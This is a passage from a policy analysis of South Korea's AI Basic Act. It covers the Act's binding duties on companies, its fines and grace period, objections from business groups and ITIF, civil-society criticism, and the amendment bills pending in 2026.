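The Council has responded by widening the goal. At its first-anniversary meeting on 8 September 2026, it said it wanted Korea to become an "irreplaceable" country in the AI supply chain as well as a top-three power (박, 2026, *국가AI전략위 2기, 기술·의제 등 글로벌 AI 핵심 공급망 박차*). Ha wants to build on the country's position in memory chips, which AI data centres everywhere need.

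In some ways, this is a more sensible aim than a rank. Another country can train a good model in a few months, but it can't build a rival to Samsung's and SK Hynix's memory businesses that quickly. If foreign AI companies depend on Korean memory, Korea also has leverage when another government restricts access to models. But "irreplaceable" is no easier to measure than "top three", and South Korea was a leading memory producer long before it had an AI policy, so the Council would need to distinguish what its own work had added from that existing strength.

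The government's numerical targets are the best answer to both objections. Meeting the target for the share of people who have used AI services would be progress regardless of how Singapore does. The target of a 10% share of the system chip market does depend on competitors, but it measures sales, and customers decide for themselves what to buy.

Ministers could set a similar target for models, such as having the best Korean model reach 80% of the leader's score on a test named in advance, and publish the result each year. The test would need regular updates, so a share of the leader's score would be more useful than a fixed number of points. The figure would have been 75% in August, when Motif 3 scored 47 and the leader 63, and 21% for the models listed in December. Publishing it would let the public check Bae's "close behind" claim. The AI Basic Act already provides for AI statistics, so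 the science ministry wouldn't need a new law to start.

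## Whether the law's duties on companies undercut its support for them

Articles 31 to 36 of the AI Basic Act contain the binding duties on companies that develop AI or offer it to others. They are a small part of the Act, and lawmakers often point out that 80 to 90% of the law is about promotion, according to the Stimson Center. But Korean business groups judge the law largely by these six articles, because companies must comply with them even if they decline subsidies.

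### Duties, fines and the grace period

The table combines ITIF's summary with the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters.

| Article | Who it binds | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 31. Transparency | Providers of generative or high-impact AI | Tell users in advance that the service runs on AI; label AI-generated output |
| 32. Safety | Companies with very large, state-of-the-art systems that could affect basic rights widely | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the science ministry |
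| 33. Checking | Companies offering AI | Decide whether a system is high-impact, or ask the ministry |
| 34. High-impact AI | Companies responsible for it | Manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep human oversight and records |
| 35. Impact assessment | The same companies | Make an effort to assess the effect on basic rights |
| 36. Representative | Large foreign companies with no office in Korea | Appoint a local representative |

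A foreign company is large enough for Article 36 if it had total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year, AI revenue of at least 10 billion won ($6.6 million), or an average of at least one million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the year.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The EU's maximum, 35 million euros, is about 2,000 times as high. ITIF lists three violations that can lead to a fine: failing to appoint a representative, failing to tell users about generative or high-impact AI, and disobeying a corrective order. The Stimson Center adds a fourth, leaking confidential information, but that is a criminal offence for individuals who handle company secrets under the Act. On ITIF's list, a company that neglects its other high-impact duties can be fined only if it also disobeys a corrective order.

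The ministry is generally not investigating or fining companies during a grace period of at least one year, which began on 22 January 2026. The exceptions are cases of serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations.

Very few systems faced the strictest duties at the start. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that the government believed no AI model in Korea or abroad met the criteria for Article 32. Models have improved a lot since January, so that view may now be out of date for the leading American companies' models.

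Korean developers were probably still well below the threshold of 10^26 operations. Motif trained its best model on 768 Nvidia B200 chips. If each chip performed 10^15 useful operations a second, reaching the threshold would take about four years. The 10,000 newer chips that Bae has discussed for the frontier project would take less than four months at the same rate. The first Korean model to fall under Article 32 could therefore be one the government has paid for.

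### What companies object to

The most quoted evidence of a burden on startups comes from Startup Alliance, a Korean startup organisation, which surveyed 101 local AI startups in December 2025. Only 2%, about two companies, had made a plan and were preparing to comply.

The survey is good evidence that startups were unprepared a month before the law took effect, but much weaker evidence that compliance is expensive. A startup could have had no plan because it lacked lawyers, because the decree was still in draft for much of that month, or because it expected few duties. Repeating the survey now would be more useful, since companies have had almost a year of guidance.

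Enquiries to the ministry's help desk give a better picture of what confuses companies. The desk had received 461 online enquiries by late September 2026, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 (46%) were about transparency and 117 (25%) were about whether a system was high-impact.

Watermarks are a common problem for companies. The ministry's guidelines let a company mark AI output invisibly, with data that only a machine can read, but the company must then also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Companies complain that this removes most of the benefit of an invisible mark. Kim reported in January that game developers were worried because a visible label can spoil a scene and regulators had allowed less disruptive methods without setting concrete standards.

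The Federation of Korean Industries (FKI), which represents large companies, sent the ministry 19 requests in October. 박동해 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, describes the main ones:

- Exempt AI that a company uses only internally, unless it is high-impact, and treat secure sharing between affiliates as internal use.
- If a company turns a general tool into a high-impact service, make that company responsible for the risks, instead of the tool's developer.
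- Replace public disclosure of high-impact safeguards with a duty on developers to give the information to the companies that use their AI.
- Narrow the definition of generative AI, which could now cover a system that only produces a score or a probability.
- State clearly that AI for early drug research, such as predicting toxicity, is not high-impact.

Most of these requests are about who the law covers, and the government could grant several without weakening anyone's protection. Under the third, however, patients and loan applicants would lose information that the law now makes public, although companies that buy AI would learn more about it, which is an improvement.

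The FKI also wanted the ministry to finish its rules. The ministry had published a draft notice on high-impact duties in March and another on safety for the largest systems in July, and neither was final by late October. This delay is the companies' best argument, because a developer can build a compliance system around a draft and then have to rebuild it when the final version comes out.

Low fines don't fully resolve the complaint about uncertainty either. Financial News' *As the 'AI Basic Act' Becomes the First in the World* (2026), an editorial from the week the Act took effect, reports that companies fear losing customers' trust if they become known as lawbreakers. For a startup selling to hospitals or banks, that loss of trust could easily cost more than a 30 million won fine.

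Choi Kyoungjin, a law professor at Gachon University, made the same point more generally: "What is worse than strict regulation is unclear regulation." He told Financial News that the Act's definition of high-impact AI confuses the size of a system's effect with the risk it poses. For example, a system that decides many people's loans has a large effect even if it rarely makes a mistake.

### ITIF's case against Articles 31 to 36

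ITIF goes further than the Korean business groups. It wants the Assembly to replace most of these duties, and thinks they undercut the parts of the law that promote the industry.

ITIF objects to labels because people who want to deceive can strip them out. Users may also start to trust anything without a label, including fakes on foreign sites that don't follow Korean law. ITIF prefers voluntary standards that attach a secure record of origin to any file, along with specific laws against harms such as election deepfakes.

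This argument is convincing for deliberate deception but less so for an honest company's chatbot, because the company can tell customers they are talking to a machine whether or not a watermark survives. Dropping the duty would also save exporters little, because the EU has applied similar transparency rules since 2 August 2026 (이광욱, 2026, *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*).

ITIF's criticism of the computing threshold in Article 32 is stronger. The amount of computing used in training is a poor guide to the harm a model can do, and developers can make a model much more capable afterwards with little extra computing. ITIF wants the AI Safety Institute to test systems in use and publish the results. The decree's extra criteria help exempt harmless large models, but they don't cover dangerous models below the threshold.

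ITIF argues that Articles 33 to 35 will lead companies to produce reports without making their systems safer. It wants each ministry to set measurable targets for AI in its own field instead. That could work well for medical devices, where regulators already judge performance. It would be harder for hiring, because a ministry would first have to decide what rejection rate is fair. ITIF doesn't estimate the cost of the current paperwork or of its alternative, so it is unclear which would be cheaper for a small firm.

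ITIF's weakest criticism is of Article 36, which it says holds foreign firms to stricter rules and leaves loopholes for Korean ones. The duties on labelling, safety and high-impact AI apply to both. The local representative required by Article 36 gives the ministry someone to contact when a company has no Korean office, and the ministry can reach Korean companies without one. The Financial News editorial warns of the opposite problem, that foreign companies will escape the law in practice while Korean ones bear its full weight. That seems more realistic, since a local representative may have little control over a parent company abroad.

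### Too little protection

Civil society groups think the Act already gives industry too much. According to the Stimson Center, South Korea's human rights commission warned that the unclear decree would probably create gaps and loopholes. Human rights lawyers add that the Act does little for victims of AI impersonation or fraud.

The Stimson Center's example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images of the people in them. The AI Basic Act would require a label on such an image and allow a fine of up to 30 million won, but would give the person in the photograph no remedy. Another Korean law fills part of this gap. Under it, people who make sexual deepfakes for distribution face up to five years in prison or a fine of about 50 million won. Victims of other AI harms have less legal protection.

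There is a more ordinary gap in loan decisions. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised it at a seminar on 16 November, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (김, 2026). The Act's duties fall on businesses that provide AI. A bank that builds its own system for screening applicants could argue that it provides loans, not AI. It might then decide that it need not tell applicants about the system, and people who don't know that AI assessed them are unlikely to challenge the result.

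Kang said only that the law should rule out the bank's argument, not that the argument was correct. The exemption the FKI requested wouldn't help the bank, because it excludes high-impact AI, and the Act lists loan screening as high-impact. So the FKI, a business lobby, and Kang, a critic of the law's protections, could accept the same amendment on this question.

Human involvement also makes it harder to tell which systems count as high-impact. Jie reported that officials in January described high-impact AI as fully automated and thought that, at most, self-driving cars with the highest levels of automation would qualify. If a bank employee signs off on an AI-generated score, the bank's system may fall outside that description even if the employee almost always follows the score. Kang wanted clearer criteria for how much influence an AI must have to qualify.

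The critics' best evidence is the government's narrow reading of the Act, under which the strongest protections applied to almost nobody when the law took effect. This also weakens the companies' case, because duties that apply to so few can't yet have burdened the industry much. So far, most companies have only had to label their output and work out whether the stricter rules apply to them. Even the hypothetical imaging startup in Wonju would have to make that check before selling its software.

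Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service told the same seminar that the Act also contains too little about compensation and about how developers and operators share the blame for an accident. He expects blame to become harder to assign as AI agents carry out long tasks without supervision, because investigators may not be able to tell which step went wrong. But he wanted the Assembly to study the economic and social effects of any new rule before passing it.

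Writers and artists have a different complaint, more about the master plan than the Act. Sixteen of their organisations demanded on 13 January that the government withdraw the draft plan, which they said let AI companies use copyrighted works at almost no cost. The final plan, published the following month, made licensing the preferred option but did not require it in every case.

### Does the law bring investment?

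The ministry argues that the Act helps companies because clear rules make it easier to plan and invest. Yoo, the former minister, said much the same on the day the Act passed. Kim Kyung-man, the ministry's AI policy chief, has added that people will use AI more readily if they trust it. He also acknowledged the law's limits, telling reporters in January that it "didn't pass because it's perfect."

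There is very little evidence that the AI Basic Act has brought investment to South Korea or kept it there. Companies have announced enormous spending on data centres since January, but they cite power, land, permits, tax and demand for AI as their reasons. Several of the largest projects also began before the Act took effect. No major investor appears to have said publicly that it came or stayed because of the Act.

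The evidence that the law drives companies away is just as weak. In the reported complaints, business groups describe confusion and the risk of doing work twice, but they don't name a company that has cancelled a product or moved abroad because of the Act. Motif may move abroad, but the reasons are money and chips.

Comparing spending on different uses of AI within South Korea would reveal more about whether the duties discourage investment than tracking total AI investment, where the worldwide boom would outweigh any effect of a Korean law with small fines. If the duties do discourage investment, spending on AI for lending, hiring and medicine should grow more slowly than spending on AI for uses such as factory planning, where most systems face no high-impact duties. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would show little until the ministry starts enforcing the law.

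The ministry's argument also depends on the rules being clear, which they aren't yet. Eight months after the Act took effect, a quarter of online enquiries were still about what counts as high-impact AI. The ministry can't fairly claim that the law has removed uncertainty until it finishes its notices. Any costs to companies from waiting for those notices shouldn't be attributed to the rules themselves.

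### "We cannot afford to slow down"

Bae addressed the wider conflict between speed and safety on 16 September 2026, in a social media reply to recent calls for slower AI development from Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk. Bae wrote that South Korea did not have the luxury of slowing down, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Güney Kore Bilim Bakanı Bae*, which cites the Korean news agency Yonhap.

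He argued that a country already in the lead can adjust its speed, while one still catching up is in a completely different position. In his view, the gap between countries that can build the most advanced models and those that can't will spread from technology to industrial competitiveness and national security. He also urged caution about unlimited acceleration and said the country must work to make AI safe.

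Three weeks earlier, Bae had told the cabinet that Korea had secured its place in the top three. Both statements can be true because third place is far behind second, so the government can cite the ranking to claim success and the gap to argue for urgency.

His argument is reasonable for training models. A pause by Korean developers would do little to reduce the risks from frontier AI, because their models are well behind the most capable ones. But it is a poor argument for weak rules on how companies use AI. A faulty loan system harms an applicant equally however its underlying model ranks, and a bank can explain its decisions without delaying anyone's research.

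The Act mostly reflects this difference already. Apart from Article 32, its duties concern how companies offer and use AI, and none of them requires a developer to stop training a model. The law's duties on companies therefore conflict with its support for them less than the public argument suggests. The conflict could grow if the frontier project succeeds, because the ministry would then be both the main funder of a very large model and responsible for checking its safety.

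### Amendments and the end of the grace period

Members of the Assembly are already trying both to tighten and to loosen the duties. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that they introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, and describes eight of them.

| Sponsor | Party | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Hoon-gi | Democratic | State that developers may train AI on data that isn't personal |
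| Kim Woo-young | Democratic | No label for simple editing, such as colour correction |
| Ahn Cheol-soo | People Power | Developers add machine-readable marks; service companies add visible labels |
| Kim Hyun | Democratic | Companies must limit what AI agents can do and manage their security |
| Kim Sung-won | People Power | The state can designate and control models that threaten national security |
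| Jeon Jong-deok | Progressive | Count AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact |
| Chae Hyun-il | Democratic | Security reviews before public bodies use AI |
| Not named | – | Policies to protect children and teenagers from AI harm |

The first three bills would make things easier, or at least clearer, for companies. Most of the others would add duties or controls. Both main parties have members on each side, so a change of government wouldn't necessarily settle the direction of the law. The Council's November framework favours amending the Act over passing new laws, so it will probably lead to more such bills.

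Ahn told The Asia Business Daily that the Assembly should revise the Act at least once a year and lean towards promotion. Regular revision would keep the rules up to date, but it would also give companies less of the predictability they are asking for. The change in his own bill on labels is worth making soon. It would make the company that controls the model responsible for the technical work and the company that deals with the user responsible for the visible label.

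The more urgent decision is whether to extend the grace period on fines. The Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to do so on 8 December 2026, according to 김시소 (2026), *경총 "AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야"*. The federation complained that the transparency standards were still unclear and that the notice on high-impact duties was not final. It argued that the ministry should clarify the rules before it punishes anyone, in keeping with the law's purpose of promoting the industry.

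The government had not announced whether it would extend the minimum one-year period, with about six weeks left. Officials said in January that they might, depending on international standards and market conditions. The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk AI in areas such as hiring and credit scoring to December 2027, which gives companies an argument for delay.

The Stimson Center recommends phasing in enforcement with higher fines instead of extending the whole grace period. Phasing makes sense because some duties are easier to meet than others. Telling users that a service runs on AI is simple, and companies have had almost a year to prepare, so the ministry could start enforcing that duty in January 2027. It would be unfair to punish companies under the high-impact rules before the notice explaining them is final, but the ministry controls when the notice is published and could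 tie the extension to a publication date. An open-ended extension would remove much of the pressure to finish the notice and leave loan applicants waiting for protections that the Assembly approved in 2024.
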